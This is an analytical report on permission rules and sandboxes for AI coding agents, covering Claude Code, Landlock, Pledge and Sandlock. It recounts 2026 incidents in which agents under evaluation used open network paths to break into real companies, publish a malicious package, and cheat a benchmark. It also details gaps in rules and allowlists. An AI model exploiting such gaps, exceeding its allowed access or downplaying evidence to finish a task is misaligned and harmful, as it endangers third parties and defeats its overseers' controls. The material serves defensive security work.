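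Cutting the number of rules can make a policy less safe. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (Im, Chen and Wallach, 2018) traced 16,100 changes to Google's policy between 2012 and 2018. In one of them, a Google engineer cut the number of rules from about 1,000 to 200, but the number of individual permissions the policy allowed rose from 214,000 to 2,315,000. This happened because the engineer had replaced many narrow rules with a broad one that let programs do almost anything.

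The engineer did this deliberately, so the policy wouldn't block programs while Google developed stricter rules. But a developer who wants a shorter policy for an agent can easily do the same thing by replacing ten rules for particular files with one rule for the whole disk.

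## Permission rules in coding agents

People who configure coding agents can replace ten narrow permission rules with one broad rule, often by using a single asterisk. The harness checks the agent's proposed actions against these rules before the operating system's limits apply. Claude Code is the most useful example because Anthropic documents its rules in detail and several studies from 2026 examined them.

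### How Claude Code decides a request

A Claude Code rule names a tool, often followed by a pattern in brackets. The tool called Bash runs shell commands. An allow rule lets an action go ahead without a prompt, an ask rule makes Claude Code check with the user, and a deny rule blocks the action. This settings file, adapted from an example by Anthropic, is for a small JavaScript project:

```
{
  "permissions": {
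    "allow": ["Bash(npm run lint)", "Bash(npm run test *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny":  ["Read(./secrets/**)"]
  }
}
```

Claude Code goes through the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides. With the sandbox off and Claude Code in its "Manual" mode, five requests would turn out like this:

| The agent's request | Matching rule | What Claude Code does |
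|---|---|---|
| Run `npm run lint` | Allow | Runs it |
| Run `npm run lint --fix` | None, because a rule without an asterisk matches only that exact command | Asks the user |
| Run `npm run test` and `npm run build` as one command | Allow, but only for the first half | Asks the user |
| Run `git push origin main` | Ask | Asks the user |
| Open `secrets/key.txt` with the file-reading tool | Deny | Refuses |

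In Claude Code, a more specific rule does not override a more general one. If the file denied all `git` commands and allowed `git status`, Claude Code would still refuse `git status`. Someone used to Seatbelt, where the last matching rule applies, could easily expect the exception to work.

When no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. Manual mode usually prompts the user for approval, although Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking. In auto mode, a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the action. Another mode skips the prompts.

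Users can also add hooks, their own programs that Claude Code runs before it checks the rules. A hook can block an action, but as Anthropic explains, a hook's approval does not override a deny or ask rule. A mod, a newer kind of plugin, can approve an action that a deny rule blocks, unless an organisation manages the installation or the user's account.

### Rules that are easy to misread

Anthropic's guide to the rules describes many cases in which a rule's effect is hard to guess from its text:

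- `Bash(ls *)` covers only the command `ls`, which lists files. Without the space, `Bash(ls*)` also covers any other program whose name starts with those letters.
- `src/**` in an allow rule means the `src` folder at the top of the current directory. In a deny rule, it means every folder called `src`, however deeply nested.
- `Read(/secrets/**)` in a project's settings protects that project's `secrets` folder. In the user's personal settings, the same rule protects a `secrets` folder inside Claude Code's own configuration directory, and the project's folder stays readable.
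- `Grep(docs/**)` looks like a rule about searching the `docs` folder. Claude Code accepts it but never matches a search against it, so a deny rule written this way blocks nothing. The author has to write a `Read` rule instead.

Some of these choices make mistakes safer. Interpreting `src/**` narrowly in allow rules and broadly in deny rules, for example, means a careless author will usually grant too little access. The mistakes with `/secrets/**` and `Grep` are more serious because they leave files unprotected without stopping any work.

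The rules may also be spread over several files. Anthropic describes personal settings, shared project settings, private project settings and an organisation's managed settings. When two files set the same single value, Claude Code uses the value from the higher-ranking file, but it combines lists of rules. A deny rule in any file therefore blocks an action that another file allows, and an allow rule in any file widens access unless a deny or ask rule also matches. Claude Code can display all the active rules with the file each came from, which is a better way to review a policy than opening one file.

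Users create many of these rules by answering prompts. If the user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves an allow rule that applies to every later session in the same repository. The policy then grows one approval at a time, much as it does in learning mode.

The rule language also changes over time. An older page of Anthropic's documentation describes Bash rules as prefix matches, which compare only the beginning of a command. The current version allows an asterisk anywhere in the pattern. Someone who learned the rules from the older page could misread a newer settings file.

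### How the rules interact with the sandbox

In the settings file above, the deny rule stops Claude Code's reading tool from opening anything in `secrets`. It also blocks common shell commands that name a file there. But the test command matches an allow rule, so it starts without a prompt, and the harness does not detect it if the tests themselves open `secrets/key.txt`.

If the sandbox is on, it blocks this access, because Claude Code copies the deny rule's path into the sandbox's configuration, which the operating system enforces. With the sandbox off, which is the default, the tests can read the file.

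Turning on the sandbox can also weaken some of the harness's rules. According to Anthropic, an ask rule for all Bash commands normally has no effect on commands that run inside the sandbox, because Claude Code treats the sandbox as a substitute for the prompt. More specific ask rules, like the one for `git push`, still work.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may request to run it again outside. An allow rule that matches the command also approves this retry, so a user who only meant to skip the permission prompt has also allowed the command to run outside the sandbox if it fails inside. A separate setting turns off these retries.

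The list of allowed domains may also be less strict than users expect. By default, when a host is not on the list, Claude Code lets the user decide in Manual mode and allows the connection in the mode that skips prompts. To block all unlisted hosts, the user has to turn on a second setting, `strictAllowlist`.

Each of these behaviours is documented and has a practical reason. But together they mean an author who understands the permission rules and the sandbox separately can still be wrong about what the combination allows.

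### What public repositories contain

In September 2026, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues at the software company Red Hat scanned 3,171 public GitHub repositories containing configuration for coding agents (*Scanning the Harness*, 2026). They classed 2,660 of these as setups, which combined at least two kinds of component, such as agent settings and declarations of outside tools. The other 511 were collections of skills, which are reusable instructions for particular tasks.

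| Found in the repository | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with that kind of component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings with a broad execution grant | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| A skill with broad preapproval for tools | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| A tool package with no fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| At least one of these | 409 | 15.4% | |

A broad execution grant preapproves every shell command or every use of a powerful program, such as the Python interpreter. Preapproval in a skill doesn't last as long, because Claude Code clears it when the user sends the next message.

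The packages without a fixed version account for most of the 15.4%. They are a risk because the same line of configuration may start different software later, but they are not permission rules. Only 165 setups (6.2%) had one of the two kinds of broad permission.

The study's scanner wrongly flagged rules allowing every use of `find`, a program that searches for files, because `find` can also start other programs. According to Claude Code's documentation, a general rule for `find` does not approve uses that run commands or delete files.

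Kapner and colleagues had written a second program to check the scanner's findings, but it contained the same misunderstanding. They had to withdraw 62 findings. The number of repositories counted as having a broad execution grant fell from 83 to 67, which means almost a fifth had been misclassified.

These specialists studied the rules full time, and their two programs agreed on nearly 99% of the findings they could settle. But both programs relied on the same reading of the language, so their agreement did not protect against the error. The error is good evidence that the rules are obscure even to auditors, and it shows that obscurity can make a policy look looser than it is.

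Some judgements were difficult even when the text was clear. One of the researchers reviewed 743 of the classifications and agreed with 93.3% of them. Agreement fell to 70.7% in the 157 cases that had needed an AI model's judgement, such as whether a file was a real configuration or a template.

Kapner and colleagues measured only what the settings declared, so their 2.5% figure is not a rate of misconfiguration or of successful attacks. They did not check whether anyone used the settings, whether the owners wanted such broad access, or whether a sandbox contained it. Claude Code also ignores a project's allow rules until the user has agreed to trust the folder.

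It is also a poor guide to how many users have broad rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports, from users' own settings in June 2026, that 49.5% of active command-line users had created a Bash allow rule by hand. It gives 5% for rules allowing any shell command and another 43% for rules allowing a whole programming language, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent.

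The wording does not specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, 48% of users had a very broad rule, and in the second about 24% did. Both figures are far above 2.5%, most likely because people keep these rules in unpublished personal files. If so, public repositories show the rules people are willing to share with colleagues rather than the ones they use when in a hurry.

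### What a denylist leaves open

Users who find an allowlist too restrictive may prefer to allow most commands and deny the dangerous ones. Such a denylist blocks only the commands its author thought of. If 20 commands on a machine can cause a certain kind of damage and the author thinks of 8, the agent can still run the other 12.

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examined 1,709 denylists written for AI agents and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% did not fully block the operations they were meant to block.

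Harness rules are especially prone to this because they match the text of a command, while the person writing the rule cares about what the command does. Anthropic explains that a deny rule for a command covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Such a rule can still prevent ordinary mistakes by an agent that works in the usual way, but it is much weaker against an agent that looks for another route after a refusal, as some of those tested by Davidovich and colleagues did.

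### Security rules written as prose

Developers write many restrictions on agents in plain English rather than in a policy language. These go in an instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md`, which the model reads when it starts work. A typical restriction might be never to commit passwords.

Agent configuration files seem to rarely declare formal permissions. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, surveyed 10,008 public repositories and collected 6,145 of these files. Fewer than 1% declared any permission boundaries, compared with 33% of GitHub workflow files. This comparison is uncertain because the program that detected the declarations was unreliable and found only 31 genuine cases. There is firmer evidence that files are copied, since 10.1% of the agent configuration files were identical to files in unrelated repositories. A mistake in one file can therefore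 spread to others, as it does when programmers copy system call filters.

Yan (2026) asked in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* how many prose rules Claude Code could have enforced. Yan extracted 4,661 passages containing words like "must" or "never" from 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files. A language model classed 870 of these as security rules and judged whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could apply each one without extra code. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's answers.

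Only 4.4% of the security rules (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%) had a matching control by the strictest standard. The model's estimate was 16.6%, but it tended to count controls that covered only part of a rule. The two practitioners agreed on 111 of the 115 rules that both considered security-related.

One rule that had a match barred the agent from running a particular command for handling credentials, which a deny rule can block. A rule against committing secrets had no match, because Claude Code's permission rules apply to commands and paths and cannot detect a secret inside a file. Other rules depended on a condition, such as publishing a package only when making a release. A deny rule would block all publishing, and an allow rule would permit all of it.

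The trouble here is that the permission rules can't express some distinctions developers want. Developers write these in prose instead, which can express anything but relies on the model to comply. The strict standard makes the gap look wide, because a developer could often enforce part of a rule or write a hook for the rest. Yan also did not check what the developers had configured, so some may have enforced their rules by other means, and others may have had a suitable control but never used it.

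The extraction method found only about two thirds of the security rules in a sample of complete files, and the rules it missed may have a different match rate. On a second collection of files, the model estimated a match rate of 25.1%, but there were no human labels to correct that estimate. Even so, by every estimate, most of the rules have no matching control.

Yan's reference table of Claude Code's controls is a second case of researchers misreading that product's rules. The table described a setting that grants access to extra folders as one that restricts access, left out the protection for credentials, and was imprecise about whether the list of allowed domains blocks anything. A later check found that correcting the table would not have changed any labels.

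Instructions can change what an agent does. Yan cites a result in which removing one sentence about the scope of a task raised an agent's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. But if the model overlooks an instruction or prioritizes another, nothing blocks the action. SELinux's permissive mode at least logs each violation, whereas ignoring a line in `CLAUDE.md` may leave no record. Yan calls the file a "write-only channel" for this reason.

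In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tried to compare a rules file with a real barrier. Dhuri preregistered the hypotheses and analysis, then gave a 278-word rules file to four coding agents working on small test projects. Three of the agents also faced situations that might lead them to break a rule, for example by taking a destructive shortcut. A gate in front of a mock service blocked and logged forbidden requests.

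In 90 steps behind the gate, agents attempted forbidden actions five times, three without the rules file and two with it. The gate blocked all five attempts, which all came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model.

These numbers are too small to show whether the file helped. An error in Dhuri's script also removed the most useful comparison. In three of the four situations, the agents with the rules file and those without it always ran behind the gate, so the study could not show how often either group would have broken a rule without the gate. Dhuri's conclusion that the file acted as advice correctly describes how such files work, but the experiment did not measure how effective the advice was.

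A clearer, unplanned result came from two lines in the file that conflicted on some tasks. One told the agent to add a safeguard against duplicate requests, and the other told it to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents followed the task. The fourth, Codex, added the safeguard, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. The tests reflected Dhuri's reading of the file, so the lower score does not prove that Codex read it wrongly. In a permission language, the order of deny, ask and allow settles such a conflict the same way every time, but prose has no fixed order, and the outcome here depended on which agent read the file.

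### Where the 93% figure comes from

An ask rule protects the user only if the user reads the question. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* states that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Several papers on agent security, including the one by Parkinson and colleagues, repeat this figure. The article does not report how many users or prompts it covers, or over what period.

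In August 2026 Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97%, again without describing the sample. It also reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and took the contrast as a sign that many people approve permission requests by reflex. That is plausible, but people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, which has little to do with safety.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 990, or 99%. The relevant measure is how many of the 10 dangerous requests the reviewer stops.

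Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The model used in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than people using their own computers. Anthropic also published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers, which gave it an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. But the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as we would expect if people tire of answering them. For a tired user, an ask rule may offer little more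 protection than an allow rule.

In the March article, Anthropic reported that auto mode's reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

In auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow rules in the settings file that are broad enough to permit arbitrary code execution, since they would let commands bypass the reviewing model. It restores them when the user leaves auto mode. It finds these rules using a list of risky patterns, and Anthropic acknowledges that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

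### When the software misapplies a setting

Software can fail to enforce a correctly written policy. Claude Code's sandbox is built on Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, whose network setting lists the domains that a program may contact. An empty list should block all network access. *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in GitLab's database of security advisories, records that the runtime did not properly enforce the network limits when a policy had no allowed domains, so sandboxed code could connect to the outside. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16.

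This was a software flaw, not a misconfiguration, because the policy matched its owner's intent. *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classes it as a protection mechanism failure and rates its severity as low, at 1.8 out of 10. But it affected the people who had chosen the strictest possible network setting, and they could not have found it by rereading their policy.

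Anthropic's documentation mentions other corrections without presenting them as security advisories. Before version 2.1.268, a deny rule that named a folder through a symbolic link (a kind of shortcut) did not apply when the agent used the folder's real location. This was also a flaw by the same test, because a deny rule for a folder should protect the files in it under any name.

A user can also turn off the retries that run a failed command outside the sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a project's shared settings could turn them back on, but Anthropic has since made the user's choice final. This correction is harder to classify because the old behavior followed the usual order of precedence, in which project settings normally outrank personal ones. Users could have predicted the override if they knew that order, but otherwise they would have believed that the retries were off.

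## Agents that found an open network path in 2026

Researchers found most of the errors described so far by inspecting policies or watching volunteers, so it was usually unclear whether anyone had exploited them. In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had used unintended openings in egress rules while taking tests of their cybersecurity skills.

### Three developers and one evaluator

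Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. Anthropic runs some exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It found three incidents, covering six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. In the most serious incident, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's production data.

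Anthropic intended these exercises to run offline and told Claude in the prompt that there was no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and reports that neither company knew about the connection until the review.

Either company could have checked for open network paths. Anthropic lists several precautions that might have helped, including testing every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the runs, and reading the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly afterwards. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident, and had identified all three cases by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

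Anthropic (2026) later disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. The first review had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this is not the rate of misconfiguration. Anthropic's July post does not state how many runs had an open connection, and an agent that solved its exercise as intended could have left the connection unused.

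In a related case, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given one of Meta's models internet access during an evaluation, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service, CTV News reported. The Information broke the story, and Meta confirmed it to Fortune (2026). According to Paganini's *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* (2026), Irregular attributed the incident to the same evaluation environment.

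Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a case, discovered by Irregular, in which OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website. The site had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. The same kind of coincidence led to one of Anthropic's incidents.

These cases therefore suggest that one mistake in a shared test environment can affect every developer who uses it, much as an omission in a copied system call filter can spread between programs. They are only weak evidence that many organisations make this mistake independently.

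### What the prompt did

The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but nothing enforced this limit, just as nothing enforces the prose rules in a `CLAUDE.md` file. This claim may also have done harm, because a model that has been told it is offline has a reason to treat any company it finds as part of the simulation. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had stated that it was online.

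At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. It changed its mind in a later assessment, which found that the models had played down evidence that they were on the real internet and had taken harmful actions to finish the task.

The evidence is strongest for the model Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from that run in isolation, the copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly did so about 1% of the time. The misconfiguration made it possible to publish the package, but a more careful model might not have done so.

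The prompts also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic's July post suggests that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if they had, but later experiments give some reason to doubt this. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder to interact only with the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of cases when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

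Those experiments started from runs that had already gone wrong, so they don't show how well a limit stated at the start would work. But the runs in the incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an instruction that loses much of its effect within three turns is a poor substitute for closing the connection.

### Kimi K3 and the dispute over Inspect

In August 2026 Frontier Security, a US cybersecurity startup, reported a different kind of open network path after testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download. The test environment used Inspect, an open-source framework that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed for evaluating AI models.

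Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, explains that Frontier expected the environment to prevent outside access. The environment actually allowed some outbound traffic, including connections to GitHub. The model downloaded the benchmark's public repository and looked up the answers there, without attacking anyone.

The sandbox blocked most websites. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) reports that GitHub was on an allowlist meant for package maintenance, along with sites that distribute Python and Debian software. Frontier discovered the problem during its own testing, but could have found it earlier by reviewing the allowlist or trying to reach GitHub from inside the sandbox.

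Frontier called this a leak in the sandbox, but AISI objected. In a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), an AISI representative said that AISI had not been involved in the test, that its tool had no "inherent vulnerability" and that the issues came from how Frontier had chosen to configure it. The representative also said that Frontier had offered no evidence for its claims. Frontier maintained that it had not intentionally enabled internet access.

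Both can be right. If Frontier did not intend the access and Inspect worked as designed, this was a misconfiguration rather than a software flaw. This doesn't settle whether Inspect makes such a mistake easy to make.

In one respect it does. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a guide to the tool, explains that Inspect usually runs an agent's commands in containers managed by a program called Docker. If the user supplies no configuration, Inspect generates one that blocks all network access. But suppose the user wants to limit the container's memory and writes a configuration file like this:

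```
services:
  default:
    image: python:3.12-bookworm
    mem_limit: 0.5gb
    network_mode: none
```

This file replaces the generated one entirely, so if the user leaves out the last line, Docker's default applies and allows outbound internet access. A user who only meant to set a memory limit would have connected the agent to the internet, and nothing in the file would show it. AISI's guide explains this and tells users to include the line unless the test needs a network. The line covers only what runs inside the container, so a web search tool that runs outside it keeps its access.

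This trap doesn't fit Frontier's account, because leaving out the line would have opened the whole internet, and Frontier's sandbox blocked most of it. Somebody had written an allowlist, but neither Ticong nor Paganini says who. AISI has a strong case if Frontier wrote it. If the list came with the benchmark or a template, Frontier inherited someone else's decision but was still responsible for checking it.

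*China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (The Next Web, 2026) summarises Frontier's proposed remedy as blocking the network by default, allowing as few connections as possible and auditing what the model did. The sandbox apparently already blocked most sites by default. The opening came from an allowlist entry, and blocking everything else does not protect against a bad entry.

The entry was also very broad, because GitHub hosts both useful software and this benchmark's answers. A rule that names only a host must allow both or neither. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the documentation for the Hawk platform, shows a more precise rule that permits downloads from one organisation's GitHub repositories. Deleting the entry would have been enough if the test needed no software from GitHub. Otherwise, a more expressive policy language could have allowed the necessary software while blocking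 the answers.

### Flaws and deliberate access

News reports have described many of these cases as escapes or breakouts, which is misleading when the connection was already open. Axios corrected its story *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* for this reason, noting that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not escape their testing environment.

OpenAI's models did get past a working barrier. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the research environment included a service that gave agents controlled access to software packages. From 8 July, agents exploited a vulnerability in that service to reach the public internet. They then compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

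Nobody could have found this opening, or the flaw in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, by rereading the policy. This opening and the one in the Kimi K3 case both existed because agents needed software packages. A sandbox with no network route would have prevented both, but it would also have ruled out tasks that require downloads.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

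AISI intended the access, so this was not a misconfiguration. But the network policy allowed far more access than necessary, because downloading tools does not require the entire internet. AISI now plans finer network controls for these exercises and will require a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default.

AISI also noticed the problem much sooner than Anthropic did. Its security team spotted unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour. The team relied on general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation itself.

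AISI's figures give a rough idea of what agents may do with an open connection. Its rate was 10 in 122 runs, or about 8%, which is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's 1 in 23,500. The tasks differed, and in some of AISI's runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. But every AISI run had internet access, whereas most of the environments in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations are not connected, so Anthropic's low rate offers little reassurance to someone who has left a connection open.

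### Whether the policy language was to blame

These incidents fit poorly with the idea that powerful, obscure languages cause dangerous misconfigurations, because none of the parties involved blames a language that was hard to read. Anthropic cites a misunderstanding and missed checks, and Meta cites a misconfiguration by its evaluator. In the Kimi K3 case, the two sides disagree about who was responsible for an overly broad allowlist.

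The Irregular exercises did not need an expressive policy language either. Their intended network policy was to allow no internet access, which is about the simplest rule possible and takes one line in Docker. An author who needs to let an agent append to one file and read one folder can misconfigure the policy in many more ways.

Divided responsibility explains Anthropic's case at least as well. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) envisages senior owners and technical leads deciding together how to contain each evaluation. When one company writes the prompt and another builds the environment, each may assume the other has closed the connection, and a clearer policy language would not help if neither looked at the policy.

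Disclosures of this kind seldom include the policy itself. Anthropic's July post does not reproduce the network settings, and neither Ticong nor Paganini prints Frontier's allowlist. "Misunderstanding" could mean that nobody discussed internet access, or that someone misread a configuration file, in which case the policy language would be partly at fault.

Such a misreading would be easy to make. METR's Hawk can run the same kind of configuration file as Inspect does with Docker, but it normally runs the containers on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. For a sandbox with a single container and Hawk's standard settings, the results are:

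| What the user supplies | Inspect with Docker | Hawk with Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| No configuration file | No internet | No internet |
| A file with `network_mode: none` | No internet | No internet |
| A file that does not mention the network | Internet access | No internet |

The third row is a clear case of obscurity without much expressiveness, because the same text means different things depending on which system enforces it. Someone who wrote a file for Hawk's Kubernetes sandboxes and then ran it unchanged in Docker locally would open the connection. METR warns that other systems isolate sandboxes differently and advises users to verify the isolation on each one. This difference shows that an "open default" and an "obscure language" can be the same fault, though there is no evidence that it caused any of the 2026 incidents.

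Network openings are also likely to be overrepresented among the known incidents because of how people found them. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts began by looking for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. It was not designed to find an agent that read a private file through a badly written SELinux or AppArmor rule. Such an agent would also be less likely to affect an outside company that might complain.

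Agents can also use openings other than network paths. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (2026) reports that frontier models reliably exploit common container misconfigurations when asked to.

To find out whether a policy language contributed to an incident, investigators would need the configuration and an account of what its author thought it allowed. METR may be able to get part of this for the Anthropic cases, because its agreement gives it wide access to transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. But Irregular built the test environments and has been conducting its own investigation.

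## Simpler policy interfaces and what they give up

Blocking all network access takes one line in Docker, but most agents need something between no access and full access. Several systems make such policies easier to write by offering fewer choices, much as developers in the Bristol study wanted. They differ in how much they can express of the earlier requirement, in which an agent reads one project folder, appends to one log file and connects to one host:

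| | Read one folder | Append to one log | Connect to one host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge and Unveil | Yes | Can limit writing to the log, but not to appending | No, every host or none |
| Landlock | Yes | Can limit writing to the log, but not to appending | No, only to a port on any host |
| Sandlock | Yes | Can limit writing to the log, but not to appending | Yes, at the addresses it finds at startup |

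### Pledge and Unveil

On OpenBSD, a Unix-like system known for prioritising security, a program can restrict itself with two system calls. Pledge limits the kinds of operation it may perform, and Unveil limits the files it can see. A C program could come close to the requirement like this:

```
unveil("/home/ana/project", "r");     /* read this folder */
unveil("/home/ana/agent.log", "w");   /* write to this file */
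pledge("stdio rpath wpath inet dns", NULL);
```

Each word in the last line is a "promise" that stands for a group of permissions. For example, `rpath` allows opening files for reading and `inet` allows internet connections. OpenBSD's *pledge* manual page lists 71 system calls under `stdio`, the promise for basic input and output. The last line also stops the program from unveiling more files, because it leaves out the `unveil` promise.

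Some of the mistakes from the Bristol study would be harder to make here. A developer can't forget to let the program exit, because even an empty list of promises allows that. Starting other programs requires the promise `exec`, which is much easier to notice among five words than one extra call in a list of 30.

In exchange, the author loses some distinctions. `inet` covers every host and lets the program accept connections as well as make them. The `w` lets the program overwrite the log.

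The biggest limitation for coding agents, which run other people's programs all the time, is that these restrictions don't automatically carry over to the programs they start. A program that the agent starts has no pledge unless the author fills in the second argument, which is `NULL` above. According to OpenBSD's *unveil* manual page, the new program also starts without any unveils. OpenBSD designed unveil for developers confining their own programs, and its manual calls hiding files from arbitrary programs "a dangerous concept".

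The groups can change, too. In a March change note, OpenBSD (2026) announced the removal of `tmppath`, a promise that let a program create, read and write temporary files. Developers had already updated the 18 outside packages that used it, mostly by combining Unveil with ordinary file promises. A program that still requests `tmppath` gets an error, and if it ignores the error, it keeps running without the restrictions that pledge would have imposed.

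A central fix can also tighten many policies at once. Pledge used to let any code in a program open certain special files that only the C library needed. OpenBSD (2026) ended this in version 7.9, announced in May, without requiring authors to rewrite their policies.

### Landlock

Landlock gives Linux programs a similar way to restrict themselves. *Landlock*, a paper by the system's creator, Salaün, argues that policies written separately from a program tend to be unnecessarily broad. With Landlock, the developer who knows what the program needs can keep the policy next to the code and test them together. Landlock requires no administrator privileges, and child processes inherit the restrictions, so a wrapper can confine an agent and everything it starts.

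A Landlock policy in C takes dozens of lines. Salaün (2026), in *Island*, presents a shorter format, along with a tool that picks a profile based on the user's current folder. This fragment, adapted from one of the examples, covers only files:

```
abi = 6
path_beneath = [
  { allowed_access = ["abi.read_execute"], parent = ["/usr", "/lib", "/home/ana/project"] },
  { allowed_access = ["abi.read_write"], parent = ["/tmp"] },
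]
```

The group `read_execute` lets the agent run programs in the project folder, although the requirement was only for read access. An author who notices this can list individual rights instead. The number in the first line ties each group to one version of Landlock.

The kernel checks whether a rule covers the file, then the folder containing it, and so on up to the root of the disk. One rule that grants access is enough, so a policy author can't allow the project and then make an exception for `project/secrets`. They would have to list everything else in the project instead.

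Landlock's network rules can restrict which ports a program uses, but not which hosts it reaches. Salaün argues that developers usually have little reason to limit a program to one host. That may be true of a web browser, but an agent with access to private files could send them to an untrusted host on an allowed port.

*Landlock*, the kernel's guide (Salaün, October 2026), describes a less obvious problem. A policy begins by listing the rights it "handles", and Landlock denies only those. If the list omits outgoing connections, the program can connect anywhere, even though the rest of the policy looks like an allowlist. The list exists so that a kernel update won't make an existing policy stricter and break the program.

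Older kernels support fewer of these rights. The guide recommends dropping the unsupported ones, and its sample code lets the program run unconfined if Landlock is unavailable. The same program may therefore have network limits on one machine and none on another. This approach is sensible for a developer protecting users from bugs in trusted software, because a partial sandbox is better than none and users still need the program to start. It's less suitable for an agent that its owner doesn't trust.

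### Sandlock

The sandbox described in *Sandlock* takes the stricter approach and refuses to run if the kernel's version of Landlock is too old. The operator writes one policy, and Sandlock divides it among several mechanisms:

| What the operator specifies | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| Folders to read or write | Landlock |
| TCP ports, on any host | Landlock |
| System calls to block in every case | A seccomp filter |
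| Particular hosts | A supervising process, which checks the address and makes the connection itself |
| Web requests by method, host and path | A local proxy |
| Limits on memory and number of processes | The supervising process |

An operator can also give each stage of a task its own policy. In this Python example, adapted from the paper, one program reads a file and another converts the text to capitals:

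```
reader = Sandbox(fs_readable=["/usr", "/lib", "/home/ana/project"])
editor = Sandbox(fs_readable=["/usr", "/lib"])
(reader.cmd(["cat", "/home/ana/project/notes.txt"])
  | editor.cmd(["tr", "a-z", "A-Z"])).run()
```

The second program receives the text but can't open the project folder. Each policy is simple, and together they give less access than one policy covering both stages, though the operator still has to choose the stages well.

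Sandlock doesn't accept wildcards in host names. It looks up each name once at startup and keeps the result, so a service that moves to a new address during the task could become unreachable.

Sandlock's rules for web requests could help in a case like Kimi K3's, where the allowlist covered all of GitHub. But GitHub encrypts its traffic, so the operator would first have to make the sandboxed programs trust a special certificate. Otherwise, Sandlock can restrict only which hosts those programs connect to.

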